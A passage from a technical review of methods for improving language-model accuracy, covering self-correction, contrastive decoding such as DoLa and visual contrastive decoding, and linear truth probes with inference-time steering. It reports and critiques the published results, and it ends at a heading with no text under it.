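If c and r stay the same from round to round, repeated revision makes accuracy converge to c/(c + r), wherever it started. In the example above, the limit is 0.15/0.20, or 75 percent, so accuracy falls from 80 percent to 79, then to 78.2, and keeps falling toward 75. Revision helps exactly when current accuracy is below this limit, which is equivalent to the condition above.

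*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives the limit for a single question, assuming the model sees only its latest answer in each round. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) uses the same two rates and credits Liu and Meng with an independent version that covers repeated revision. Constant rates are unrealistic for a whole test, since the errors that survive one round are likely to be harder to correct. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that repeated rounds did not consistently raise accuracy, whether the model wrote its own answers or chose from given options.

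### How correct labels inflated the early results

Several early studies reported large gains from self-correction on reasoning problems. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced some of those gains to the answer key. A program had compared each answer with the key and stopped the loop as soon as the model was right. That makes r zero, so accuracy can't fall. Huang and colleagues ran the loop with and without the key, for up to two rounds:

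| Model and test | First answer (%) | Revised, using the key (%) | Revised, without the key (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

Guessing could account for most of the largest gain. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so if a program flags a model's wrong answer and the model then guesses twice among the other four, without repeating itself, it finds the right one half the time. That alone would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8 to about 88 percent.

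Huang and colleagues found two other problems with the early comparisons. Revision uses several responses, so a fair test should compare it with a method that uses the same number. When copies of GPT-3.5 criticised each other's answers on GSM8K, they reached 83.0 percent accuracy with nine responses, while a plain vote over nine responses reached 88.2 percent. Some first prompts were also needlessly weak. In a *Self-Refine* task that involved writing a sentence with up to 30 given words, revision had raised the score from 44 to 67 percent. With fuller instructions in the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8 percent, and revision lowered the score to 75.1 percent.

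Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and reached a similar conclusion. They found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets a model correct itself on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks with answers that are unusually easy to check, such as the lists in Chain-of-Verification. They identified criticism as the bottleneck, because models could usually revise well when they had reliable feedback.

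### Which tasks benefit

Those verdicts concern models from 2023 and early 2024. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five newer models and found gains on most tasks. Their clearest case was SAT, in which the model must set each variable in a logical formula to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Finding such values can be very hard, but checking them only requires substituting them into the formula. Revision removed about two-thirds of the errors on average.

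The results for DeepSeek V3.1 show how much the two rates vary by task. BBEH is a set of hard reasoning problems. The last two columns come from the study's counts of changed answers.

| Test | Before (%) | After (%) | Wrong answers fixed (%) | Right answers spoiled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 78.6 | 92.7 | 68 | 0.5 |
| BBEH, open answers | 35.3 | 47.0 | 22 | 7 |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 39.0 | 42.8 | 11 | 8 |
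| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 13.5 | 20.0 | 17 | 63 |

The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is not evidence that the model checks its answers well. It changed almost two-thirds of its right answers to wrong ones, and its score rose only because it had so few right answers to begin with. If each question had five options, random guessing would also score 20 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro started higher on this test, at 34.2 percent, and its gain of about one point was not significant.

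Within BBEH, the average gain tended to be larger on the types of problem that two other language models had rated as easier to verify (rank correlation 0.65). The study did not compare revision with a vote that used the same amount of compute, so some of the improvement may come from attempting the problem again rather than from checking the first answer. A model asked to revise can also replace good answers by default. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99 percent of turns, and its score fell.

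### Detecting an error and fixing it

To revise an answer, a model may need to notice that something is wrong, find the faulty step and work out the right answer. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, measured these abilities separately in three older models on 500 of the harder GSM8K problems. The last column shows the largest share of its right answers that each model could change to wrong ones without losing accuracy overall, calculated with the formula above.

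| Model | First accuracy (%) | Errors detected | Errors fixed | Break-even r (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 94.0 | 17 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 1.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4 | 137 of 168 | 45 of 168 | 13.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4 | 15 of 148 | 43 of 148 | 12.2 |

The weaker models fixed 27 and 29 percent of their errors, and the strongest fixed 17 percent. Li suggests that strong models make fewer but deeper errors, such as misreading the problem, while weak ones make more arithmetic mistakes that they can find by checking again. This is plausible, but DeepSeek made only 30 errors, and the margins of error overlap. The models also classified their own errors, which is a poor way to find out which kinds they fail to recognise.

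Claude fixed almost three times as many errors as it detected, so it must often have solved the problem again from scratch and reached a different answer without detecting that the first was wrong. Such a revision is more like a second sample than a check. The detection figures are also hard to interpret because they cover only wrong solutions. GPT-3.5 labelled 82 percent of its wrong solutions as wrong, but a model that labelled every solution wrong would score 100 percent.

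Giving the models their own guess about the error's location reduced GPT-3.5's fixes from 45 to 26 and Claude's from 43 to 19. DeepSeek's fixes rose from 5 to 8, which contradicts the paper's statement that hints hurt all three models, though a change of three is too small to mean much.

### Does reflection change a reasoning model's first answer?

Models trained to reason often keep writing after they reach an answer, for instance to try another method. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined these passages in eight reasoning models on five sets of math problems. They used a separate language model to mark every point in the reasoning where a possible answer appeared.

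More than 90 percent of the passages after a model's first answer repeated the previous answer or restated a right answer in another form. In most cases, fewer than 2 percent corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer used 17 to 48 percent of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

The 2 percent figure is rough, since human reviewers judged about 6 percent of a sample of the marked answers to be mistakes. The study also counts everything before the first complete answer as ordinary reasoning, so a correction made halfway through a calculation improves the first answer but doesn't count as reflection. The results therefore show that reasoning models seldom overturn a finished answer, but they don't show how often the models correct themselves before reaching one.

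Models may fail to overturn an answer partly out of habit. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested corrected an error when it appeared as someone else's work but missed the same error in their own output. Adding the word "Wait" after the error prompted many corrections, which suggests that the models were already able to make them. But the researchers added the word after text they knew was wrong. A user who doesn't know which answers are wrong would have to add it to all of them, and would need to know how many right answers it makes wrong.

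Developers can train a model to correct itself. SCoRe, for example, changes the model's weights through reinforcement learning on several turns of revision. But training on examples of reflection may not teach correction. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on reasoning that stopped at either the first or the sixth appearance of an answer. The longer examples raised final accuracy by about four points. Nearly all of that gain came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from the reflection that followed.

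### Is checking easier than answering?

Self-correction assumes that a model can judge answers better than it can produce them. This is clearly true for some problems. Finding two factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can check 83 × 97 by multiplying. But a model that can't recall a person's birth date has nothing to check its answer against.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this into a measurement. A model answers each question 128 times and scores each of its own answers. A program then keeps or gives more weight to the answers with high scores. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the answers after this selection minus their accuracy before it:

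gap = J(answers reweighted by the model's own scores) − J(all answers)

where J is average accuracy. A gap of zero means that the model's scores are no help in choosing among its answers.

On Natural Questions, the gap was below one percentage point for every Qwen2 model from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, although the largest got 41 percent of its answers right. Song and colleagues conclude that factual questions offer no room for this kind of improvement, since a model has either learned the fact or it hasn't. On 4 × 4 sudoku puzzles, the largest model's accuracy rose from 9 to 26 percent, but the smaller ones gained nothing. So it isn't enough for an answer to be easy to check in theory, because the model still has to be able to check it.

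Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) show in *The Future of Facts* that that conclusion is too strong. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a drug that cures a made-up disease, and tested them during training. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. For a while, they judged proposed answers well above chance but almost never gave the right one themselves. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly.

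One explanation is that checking needs only a choice between yes and no, while producing a name requires getting every token right. If so, the gap should be widest for facts a model has partially learned, and small for facts it has never seen or knows well. An average over a whole question set could hide it.

Commercial models show the same pattern. When Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right half the time. When shown a score, it accepted the correct one in 80 percent of cases and rejected an altered one in 88 percent. If it could judge its own answers equally well, then out of 100 answers it would keep 40 of the 50 right ones and 6 of the 50 wrong ones, so 87 percent of what it kept would be true. It would make 44 fewer false statements but also ten fewer true ones. Rejecting a wrong score doesn't supply the right one, so the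 model would make up that loss only if further samples turned up the scores it had missed.

A model's own mistakes are probably harder for it to reject than the altered scores, because they are the answers it found most plausible. In a test on weekly music charts, models rejected random songs from the top ten more reliably than songs that had held the position in question a week earlier or later. After training on an updated fact, the open models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and the new one as correct, so checking couldn't show which was current. More reasoning left GPT-5.4's overall accuracy at checking about the same but made it more likely to accept statements, whether right or wrong. When a model checks an answer against the same memory that produced it, its approval adds little support, which is a version of the philosophical problem of self-certification.

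### Revision with outside feedback

Outside feedback can help a model revise its answers better than its own criticism does. In *Self-Refine*, the gain on math problems rose from almost nothing to more than five points when the model received outside feedback on which answers were wrong. Running code or searching the web can also provide useful feedback. But Kamoi and colleagues point out that a model with a search engine could have used it for the first answer too, so a test that allows search only during revision exaggerates the benefit of revising.

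Even complete and correct feedback doesn't guarantee a good revision. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, asked 19 models for text that met exact requirements, such as a set number of words. After each draft, a program listed every requirement the text still failed to meet. With up to eight revisions, average success ranged from 17.4 percent for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The quality of the first draft did not explain such differences. On the word-count task, Llama 3.1 8B beat three other small models by 42 to 77 points when it revised the same drafts as they did. In failed attempts, models often repeated an earlier draft word for word.

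The best models can therefore act on precise feedback almost perfectly, at least when it concerns the form of a text. A program can report that a text is six words too long and let the model fix it, but equally complete feedback on a wrong birth date would have to include the correct date.

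## Contrasting two predictions to choose the next word

Contrastive decoding changes how a model chooses each token, rather than revising a finished answer. It compares two predictions of the next token, one of which should be worse than the other, and chooses a token that has a much higher probability in the better prediction than in the worse one. If both predictions are biased towards the same mistake, the comparison should cancel much of that bias.

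### Subtracting a weaker model's prediction

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, developed the method to improve long passages of text. Greedy decoding tends to make such text repetitive, and small models repeat themselves even more than large ones do. The researchers therefore ran a large model, the expert, alongside a small one, the amateur, and scored each possible next token x by

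score(x) = log p_expert(x) − log p_amateur(x)

This is the logarithm of a ratio, so a token scores highly if the expert gives it many times the probability that the amateur does. In one example, the expert was likely to repeat "Hawaii" and "Honolulu" and gave the correct continuation, "1961", a probability of only 0.1, but the contrast strongly favoured it.

Scoring tokens by the ratio alone can favor absurd tokens and give obvious ones low scores. In the same example, the expert gave the meaningless token "NetMessage" a probability of three in a billion. The amateur's probability was nearly 40,000 times lower, so "NetMessage" got the highest score. After "unic", both models gave the token that completes "unicorn" a probability of about 0.99, so its score was close to zero and worse tokens could score higher.

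Li and colleagues solved both problems with a plausibility threshold. A token remains a candidate only if the expert gives it at least α times the probability of the top token, with α usually set to 0.1. This removes "NetMessage", and after "unic" it leaves only the right token. Human judges preferred the resulting text for coherence 2.6 times as often as text from top-p sampling, but they did not check facts.

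### Contrasting layers of one model

In *DoLa*, Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to factual accuracy and took both predictions from the same model. A model normally makes its prediction by converting the output of its last layer into token probabilities. The same conversion also works on the output of earlier layers, which gives an early prediction.

Chuang and colleagues looked at these early predictions while Meta's LLaMA 7B answered a question about the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize. For "Wole Soyinka" and "1986", the predictions were still changing in the last few layers. For words such as "was" and "the", and for words copied from the question, the predictions had settled by the middle layers. The researchers inferred that the later layers may add factual knowledge, and that contrasting their predictions with an earlier layer's would bring it out.

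For each new token, DoLa works as follows:

1. It computes the final prediction, q_final, and an early prediction from each layer in a block of candidates.
2. It chooses the early layer whose prediction differs most from the final one.
3. It excludes every token whose final probability is below a tenth of the top token's.
4. It scores each remaining token by log(q_final / q_early) and converts the scores back into probabilities.

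The method measures difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If M is the average of two distributions P and Q, the divergence is ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), which is zero when P and Q are identical. The procedure adds only 1 to 8 percent to the running time. It needs some outside information, because the researchers used labelled questions to choose which block of layers to search.

### When the contrast helps and when it harms

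Suppose a model is about to name the capital of Washington State, which is Olympia, and no other token passes the threshold. Chuang and colleagues illustrate their method with the same question, but these numbers are invented:

| Token | Early probability | Final probability | Final / early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Olympia | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 |

Greedy decoding chooses Seattle, the larger and better-known city. The contrast chooses Olympia, because its probability tripled between the two layers. Now suppose that the model already has the right answer:

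| Token | Early probability | Final probability | Final / early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympia | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Tacoma | 0.02 | 0.1 | 5 |

Here greedy decoding is right, but the contrast wrongly chooses Tacoma. The threshold doesn't exclude Tacoma, because its probability of 0.1 is above the cutoff of 0.05, a tenth of the top probability.

The contrast ranks one token above another whenever its odds against the other are better in the final layer than in the early one. Tacoma's odds against Olympia improve from 1:25 to 1:5, so the contrast ranks Tacoma higher, even though the final layer still favours Olympia. The method therefore makes answers more truthful if changes between the layers usually favour the truth, but nothing in the formula ensures that they do.

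Weakening the contrast limits the errors it introduces. Some versions do this by multiplying the early term by a strength λ, so the score becomes log q_final − λ log q_early. With λ = 0.4, the contrast gets both examples right. With λ = 0.2, it makes the same choices as greedy decoding, including Seattle, and with λ = 1 it is ordinary DoLa, which chooses Tacoma. Finding a good value requires questions with known answers, and the best value for one set of questions may not suit another.

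The threshold also means that contrastive decoding can only help when the right token is already a fairly strong candidate. In the *Inside-Out* example about the Volvo B58, the model gave the wrong answer "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and the right answer "Volvo" only 0.012. If the first tokens of those answers had probabilities similar to these, the threshold would remove "Volvo" before the contrast could raise its score.

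### What DoLa's original gains consisted of

Chuang and colleagues reported that DoLa raised the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both truthful and informative by 12 to 17 percentage points across four LLaMA models. The prompt allowed the models to reply "I have no comment", which counts as truthful but uninformative. Each table cell shows the figure before and after DoLa, and the share of false answers is 100 percent minus the reported share of truthful ones.

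| Model | Truthful and informative (%) | "No comment" (%) | False (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 26.9 → 40.8 | 2.9 → 0.6 | 69.6 → 57.9 |
| LLaMA 13B | 32.4 → 44.6 | 6.7 → 2.1 | 61.2 → 51.2 |
| LLaMA 33B | 31.7 → 49.1 | 38.1 → 8.2 | 37.5 → 43.6 |
| LLaMA 65B | 34.8 → 49.2 | 19.1 → 4.8 | 49.8 → 45.7 |

The two smaller models made far fewer false statements. When asked how long to wait before reporting a missing person, the 33B model repeated the 24-hour myth with greedy decoding, but with DoLa it said that the police will take a report immediately. This model had the largest gain of the four, yet it also gave more false answers with DoLa, because it answered many questions that it had declined with greedy decoding. For example, when asked about the effects of red shoes, it had first answered "I have no comment", but with DoLa it claimed that they make it harder to hide.

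Ordinary contrastive decoding had the opposite effect on the same model. With LLaMA 7B as the amateur, the 33B model declined 62.7 percent of the questions, up from 38.1 percent. Chuang and colleagues suspect that the larger model is better at following the instruction to say "no comment" and that the contrast exaggerated this difference. If they are right, a contrast amplifies any difference between the two predictions, not just differences in factual knowledge.

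DoLa's results are weaker on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. On the strictest measure, MC1, a model gets a question right only if it scores the best true answer above every false one. DoLa raised MC1 from 25.6 to 32.2 percent for the 7B model, but it changed the scores of the other three models by no more than 1.2 points, and one of them got worse. Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026) repeated the comparison in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* and found gains of 1.6 to 2.5 points for those three.

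Another measure, MC2, is the share of the total probability that goes to true answers. It rose by 13 to 23 points in the original study. MC2 depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order. For example, if a false answer leads the only true one by 2 in log probability, the true answer's share is 12 percent. Halving the gap raises that share to 27 percent, although the model still ranks the false answer first. For this test, Chuang and colleagues also skipped the step that converts contrast scores back into probabilities, because the results were better without it. MC2 for the 7B model rose from 40.6 to 52.2 percent with that step and to 63.8 percent without it, so about half the gain came from skipping it.

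The results did not extend well to other models. *Steering off Course* (2025) found that for every model it tested outside the first LLaMA family, except Pythia, most of DoLa's improvements were not significant. Some scores for Qwen 2 7B and Llama 2 70B fell slightly. The study also tracked the probabilities of right and wrong answers through the layers, and found that both stayed low until the same layer, then began to rise. An earlier layer would then give little information about which answer is right. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that models tuned to follow instructions also start from much higher scores.

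### Finding a better prediction to contrast with

DoLa's early prediction may be close to meaningless. In *PruneCD*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of these predictions, which is higher when probability is spread more evenly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average entropy was 1.37 for the final predictions and 11.75 for DoLa's early ones. An even spread over the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens would have an entropy of 11.76. Subtracting an even spread changes every token's score by the same amount, so the top token stays the same and the method becomes greedy decoding, a special case that Li and colleagues had already noted.

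DoLa's search for the most different layer also has less effect than it appears to. In the same Llama model, it consistently chose the first layer of whichever block it was searching. Sakai and colleagues found a similar pattern in the original LLaMA 7B, where DoLa chose the first layer of its block more than 80 percent of the time on TruthfulQA. This is consistent with the original DoLa paper, where a version with a single fixed layer did about as well on that test.

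PruneCD instead takes its weaker prediction from a copy of the model that skips a few layers. To choose those layers, Yu and colleagues removed one layer at a time and picked the ones whose removal most reduced the model's multiple-choice score on TruthfulQA. The copy still produces sensible predictions. On average, 15.5 of its 25 most probable tokens were also among the full model's top 25, compared with 0.4 for DoLa's early layer.

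With this method, the share of Llama's TruthfulQA answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 37 to 79 percent. But many of those answers began with "I have no comment" and then explained why the model was unsure, which the automatic graders counted as both truthful and informative. On TriviaQA's recall questions, accuracy rose only from 67.0 to 67.5 percent, or about 55 more correct answers out of 11,313. The researchers also tuned the strength of the contrast, λ, for each test, using values between 1.0 and 1.5 for TruthfulQA but only 0.1 to 0.3 for the other question sets. At those lower values, the contrast can change the word greedy decoding would choose only when another word is fairly close to it in probability.

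Other researchers contrast a model with a copy that they have trained to be wrong. Induce-then-Contrast Decoding (ICD) trains the copy on false answers, so that subtracting its predictions should remove similar errors from the original. Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *DHI*, argue that such a copy learns only the kinds of error in its training data. They instead train it to avoid the tokens of the correct answer, which leaves it free to make many different mistakes. These are their results for Llama 2 7B Chat:

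| Decoding | TruthfulQA, MC1 (%) | Correct facts in biographies (%) | Biography requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 37.6 | 63.8 | 37.5 |
| ICD | 40.5 | 66.3 | 36.1 |
| DHI | 41.9 | 68.1 | 41.2 |

DHI made biographies modestly more accurate, and the gain is hard to attribute to extra caution because the model also answered more requests. However, the copy's weights contain information from thousands of examples with known right or wrong answers, so the gain doesn't show what the original model could do alone.

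The same applies to *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which uses a controller trained on labelled text to decide at each token whether to apply a contrast. It reports gains of up to 20 points on TruthfulQA and 7 on GSM8K. Sakai and colleagues kept DoLa's formula but chose the early layer by how narrowly or broadly it attends to the preceding text. For LLaMA 7B, one version raised MC2, the share of probability given to true answers, from DoLa's 56.5 percent to 62.8 percent, but lowered MC1, the share of questions where the best true answer ranks first, from 34.6 percent to 33.4 percent.

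### Gains that came from saying "Yes"

The most thorough tests of the designers' explanation of contrastive decoding use models that take both images and text. These models often describe objects that aren't in the picture. Visual contrastive decoding tries to prevent this by running the model twice, once on the original image and once on a copy obscured by random noise. On the noisy copy, the model should rely on guesses based on which objects usually appear together, so subtracting that prediction from the one for the original image should remove the guesses.

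In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) evaluated the method on POPE, a test of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The correct answer is "Yes" for exactly half of them. The table shows results for the model LLaVA 1.5 7B on two sets of these questions. The last two columns are calculated from the accuracy and the share of "Yes" answers.

| Question set | Decoding | Accuracy (%) | "Yes" answers (%) | "Yes" when present (%) | "Yes" when absent (%) |
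|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | Greedy | 87.1 | 39.2 | 76.3 | 2.1 |
| COCO, random | Contrastive | 88.6 | 46.4 | 85.0 | 7.8 |
| GQA, adversarial | Greedy | 80.9 | 54.0 | 84.9 | 23.1 |
| GQA, adversarial | Contrastive | 78.0 | 63.3 | 91.3 | 35.3 |

On both sets, the contrast made the model answer "Yes" more often. This raised accuracy on COCO, where the model had been answering "No" too often, and lowered it on GQA, where it was already answering "Yes" too often. Even on COCO, the rate at which the model reported absent objects more than tripled. The method is supposed to prevent this error, but the higher accuracy score hid the increase.

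The noise that obscures the image explains the shift. Yin and colleagues expected that, if the theory was right, the obscured image would make the model imagine objects. Instead, it mostly made the model answer "No". Subtracting a prediction that leans towards "No" pushes every answer towards "Yes", whether or not the object is there.

To test this explanation, they tried two tricks that have nothing to do with looking at the image more carefully. One added the words "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changed the answer to "Yes" whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" were close. These are the accuracy figures on the COCO random set:

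| Method | LLaVA 7B (%) | LLaVA 13B (%) | Qwen-VL 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.1 | 86.7 | 85.9 |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 88.6 | 89.2 | 87.7 |
| Prompt asking for "Yes" | 87.6 | 90.2 | 87.3 |
| Close calls changed to "Yes" | 89.6 | 90.0 | 88.2 |

Changing the answers that were close calls scored higher than the contrast for all three models, and the prompt scored higher than the contrast for one. Matching a score does not prove that two methods work the same way, but it shows that the score can't distinguish better perception from a greater tendency to say "Yes".

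### The threshold on its own

Another problem is that many studies compare contrastive decoding with random sampling instead of greedy decoding. Yin and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns 91.2 percent to "No" and 8.8 percent to "Yes" when asked whether an image shows a cell phone. The correct answer is "No", which greedy decoding always gives, while sampling gets it wrong 8.8 percent of the time. A threshold at a tenth of the top probability removes "Yes", because 8.8 is less than 9.12, so sampling then always gives the right answer too, without any contrast.

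They tested this by sampling with the threshold but without the contrast. On the adversarial GQA questions, this raised LLaVA 7B's score from 75.1 to 76.3 percent, compared with 76.4 percent for the full method. On the random questions, the threshold alone accounted for only 1.6 points of the 2.8-point gain. The shift towards "Yes" may explain some of the rest, since the model had been answering "Yes" to slightly under half of those questions.

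### Replacing the contrast with a constant

On a yes-no question, the contrast adds a single number to the model's preference for "Yes" over "No". If the contrast detects imagined objects, that number should vary with whether the object is in the image. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* by replacing the number with the same constant for every image, using 9,000 POPE questions.

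The best constant reached 86.86 percent accuracy, compared with 85.49 for greedy decoding and 85.89 for the best of three contrastive methods. This comparison favours the constant a little, because the researchers chose it by trying many values on the same questions. A fairer comparison replaces each method's varying adjustments with their average, which requires no tuning. Accuracy then rose from 85.04 to 86.48 percent for visual contrastive decoding and from 85.89 to 86.43 for another method, and fell by 0.11 points for the third. So varying the adjustment from image to image made two of the methods less accurate and improved the third very little.

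A separate measurement supports this. The researchers took the questions that the model answered "Yes" and used the size of the adjustment to rank wrong answers against right ones. For visual contrastive decoding, this ranked a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one 52 percent of the time, which is close to chance. The adjustment also pushed 96.5 percent of the wrong answers further towards "Yes". The other two methods did better than chance, at 64 and 69 percent, but one pushed wrong answers towards "Yes" on average and the other changed them too little to matter.

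The model did have the relevant information, since a probe could tell from the eighth of its 32 layers whether the object was present. But the probe also worked on the run with the obscured image, so Bendre and colleagues argue that the signal largely cancels when one prediction is subtracted from the other. The subtraction is meant to cancel the errors and keep the knowledge.

They found a similar pattern in image captions, where the model can write anything. The table shows the share of captions that mention at least one object that isn't in the image, so lower is better.

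| Decoding | LLaVA 7B (%) | Qwen2.5-VL 7B (%) | InternVL3 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with threshold only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

For all three models, the threshold without the contrast did better than the full method, and greedy decoding did best. When the researchers replaced the contrast in LLaVA with random noise of the same average size and spread, the share fell from 57.2 to 51.4 percent. The caption test recognises only 80 kinds of object, and the measurements inside the network cover one model and one set of questions, but the controls all support the same conclusion.

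### From images to factual text

The bias towards "Yes" depends on a test with two possible answers, so it can't explain a gain on open questions such as who wrote a book. It could affect yes-no questions about facts, so a study that uses them should report how often the model says "Yes" as well as how often it is right. The closest parallel in open-ended text is that LLaMA 33B answered "no comment" more often, and the contrast seems to have pushed the model towards one response there too.

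The problem with the threshold applies to text whenever the baseline is random sampling. It doesn't explain DoLa's results on TruthfulQA, because Chuang and colleagues used greedy decoding both with and without the contrast.

The cancelling of knowledge may not carry over to contrasting layers either. An obscured image still reveals a good deal about which objects are present, whereas an early layer may contain almost nothing about the capital of Washington State. Subtracting the early layer's prediction would then leave the knowledge in place, along with the errors if, as *Steering off Course* found, right and wrong answers emerge at the same layer. And if a false belief comes from training, the final layer may favour it even more strongly than the early layer does. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that DoLa can't correct misinformation that a model has learned.

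The constant test would need a different form for text, because adding the same number to every token's score leaves the tokens' order unchanged. One option is to subtract an early prediction made for an unrelated question. If TruthfulQA scores rose just as much, the gain would have to come from a general change in how the model answers, such as avoiding common phrases, rather than from what the layers contain about the question being asked.

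## Reading and steering a model's internal states

Contrastive decoding uses a model's inner layers only through the tokens they would predict. Researchers can also work directly with the numbers inside the network. If some pattern in those numbers marks true statements, a probe can detect it, as in the *Inside-Out* measure of hidden knowledge. Strengthening that pattern while the model writes might also make its answers more truthful. Researchers have had more success detecting such patterns than using them to correct answers.

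### How a linear probe works

Llama 3.1 8B represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers, called activations, and updates the list at each of its 32 layers. To train a probe, researchers give the model statements that they know to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France." They usually save the activations at the final full stop, because by then the model has processed the whole sentence. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, subtract the average activations from each list and then fit

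P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w · h))

Here h is the adjusted list of activations at one layer, and w is a list of weights of the same length. The product w · h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the rest of the formula turns that sum into a probability. Training adjusts w until true statements get high probabilities and false ones get low probabilities. Geometrically, w is an arrow in 4,096-dimensional space. The further a statement's h lies along that arrow, the higher the probability the probe assigns to the statement being true, so researchers call w a truth direction.

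A simpler method subtracts the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones. Suppose each list of activations has only two entries, and the average is (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. The difference is (2, 0), so only the first entry separates true from false.

Studies often score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. A score of 0 means the probe ranks every pair in the wrong order.

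The labels record what people know, which may differ from what the model has learned. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". The statement is false, but a model that never saw Bissau in training has no information either way, and a two-label probe must still classify the statement as true or false. In 16 open models, they found a third signal, distinct from both true and false, for statements about invented things such as the city of Staakess. They also found that common probes did not give a reliable direction that carried over between datasets, and that in some settings the probes did worse than asking the model.

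### Adding a truth direction while the model writes

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) used probes to change a model's answers. The method acts on attention heads, the components in each layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on TruthfulQA questions paired with answers that people have marked true or false, and record the output of every attention head.
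2. Train a separate probe on each head and test it on pairs left out of its training. The best head's probe was right 83.3 percent of the time.
3. Keep the K heads with the most accurate probes.
4. For each of these heads, subtract the average output for false answers from the average for true ones. Scale the result to length one and call it θ. Also measure the standard deviation s of the head's outputs along θ.
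5. While the model writes, add α × s × θ to the output of each chosen head at every token, where α sets the strength.

In the two-number example, θ is (1, 0). If s is 0.4 and α is 5, the method adds 2 to the first entry, which moves an average false answer from (1, 1) to (3, 1), the position of an average true one.

The best-known result is for Alpaca, an early model made by tuning LLaMA 7B to follow instructions. Its TruthfulQA score, which multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, rose from 32.5 to 65.1 percent. Random directions had little effect, so the gain depended on the direction found using the labels.

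On the multiple-choice version of the test, however, Alpaca's accuracy rose only from 27.8 to 31.9 percent. The rise should have been larger if steering had mainly made the model better at telling true answers from false ones. Much of the gain probably came from changes in how the model phrased its answers or which questions it answered, since stronger steering also produced more replies of "I have no comment". Gains on other question sets were small.

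### Negated sentences

A truth direction is useful only if it still works on sentences unlike the ones in its training data. Poulis and colleagues tested this by training probes on plain statements about cities and applying them to negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia."

In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes were almost perfect on plain statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to zero, so they classified true statements as false and false ones as true. This would happen if the early layers registered only whether the city and the country belong together. A probe would then classify "Paris is not in Australia" as false because Paris and Australia don't belong together, even though the word "not" makes the sentence true. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

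The best layer also depends on the task. Probes became accurate only in later layers for sums such as 37 + 15 = 52 and for statements about how many of five cities are in a given country. With two cities instead of five, probes became accurate about as early as they did for plain facts, perhaps because the model can compare two facts without counting.

Poulis and colleagues found that prompting the model to judge whether a statement was correct changed the truth directions and could help them transfer between factual tasks. All four of their models had 9 billion parameters or fewer, but the results suggest that a direction found at one layer with one prompt may not be the model's only or best representation of truth.

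### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

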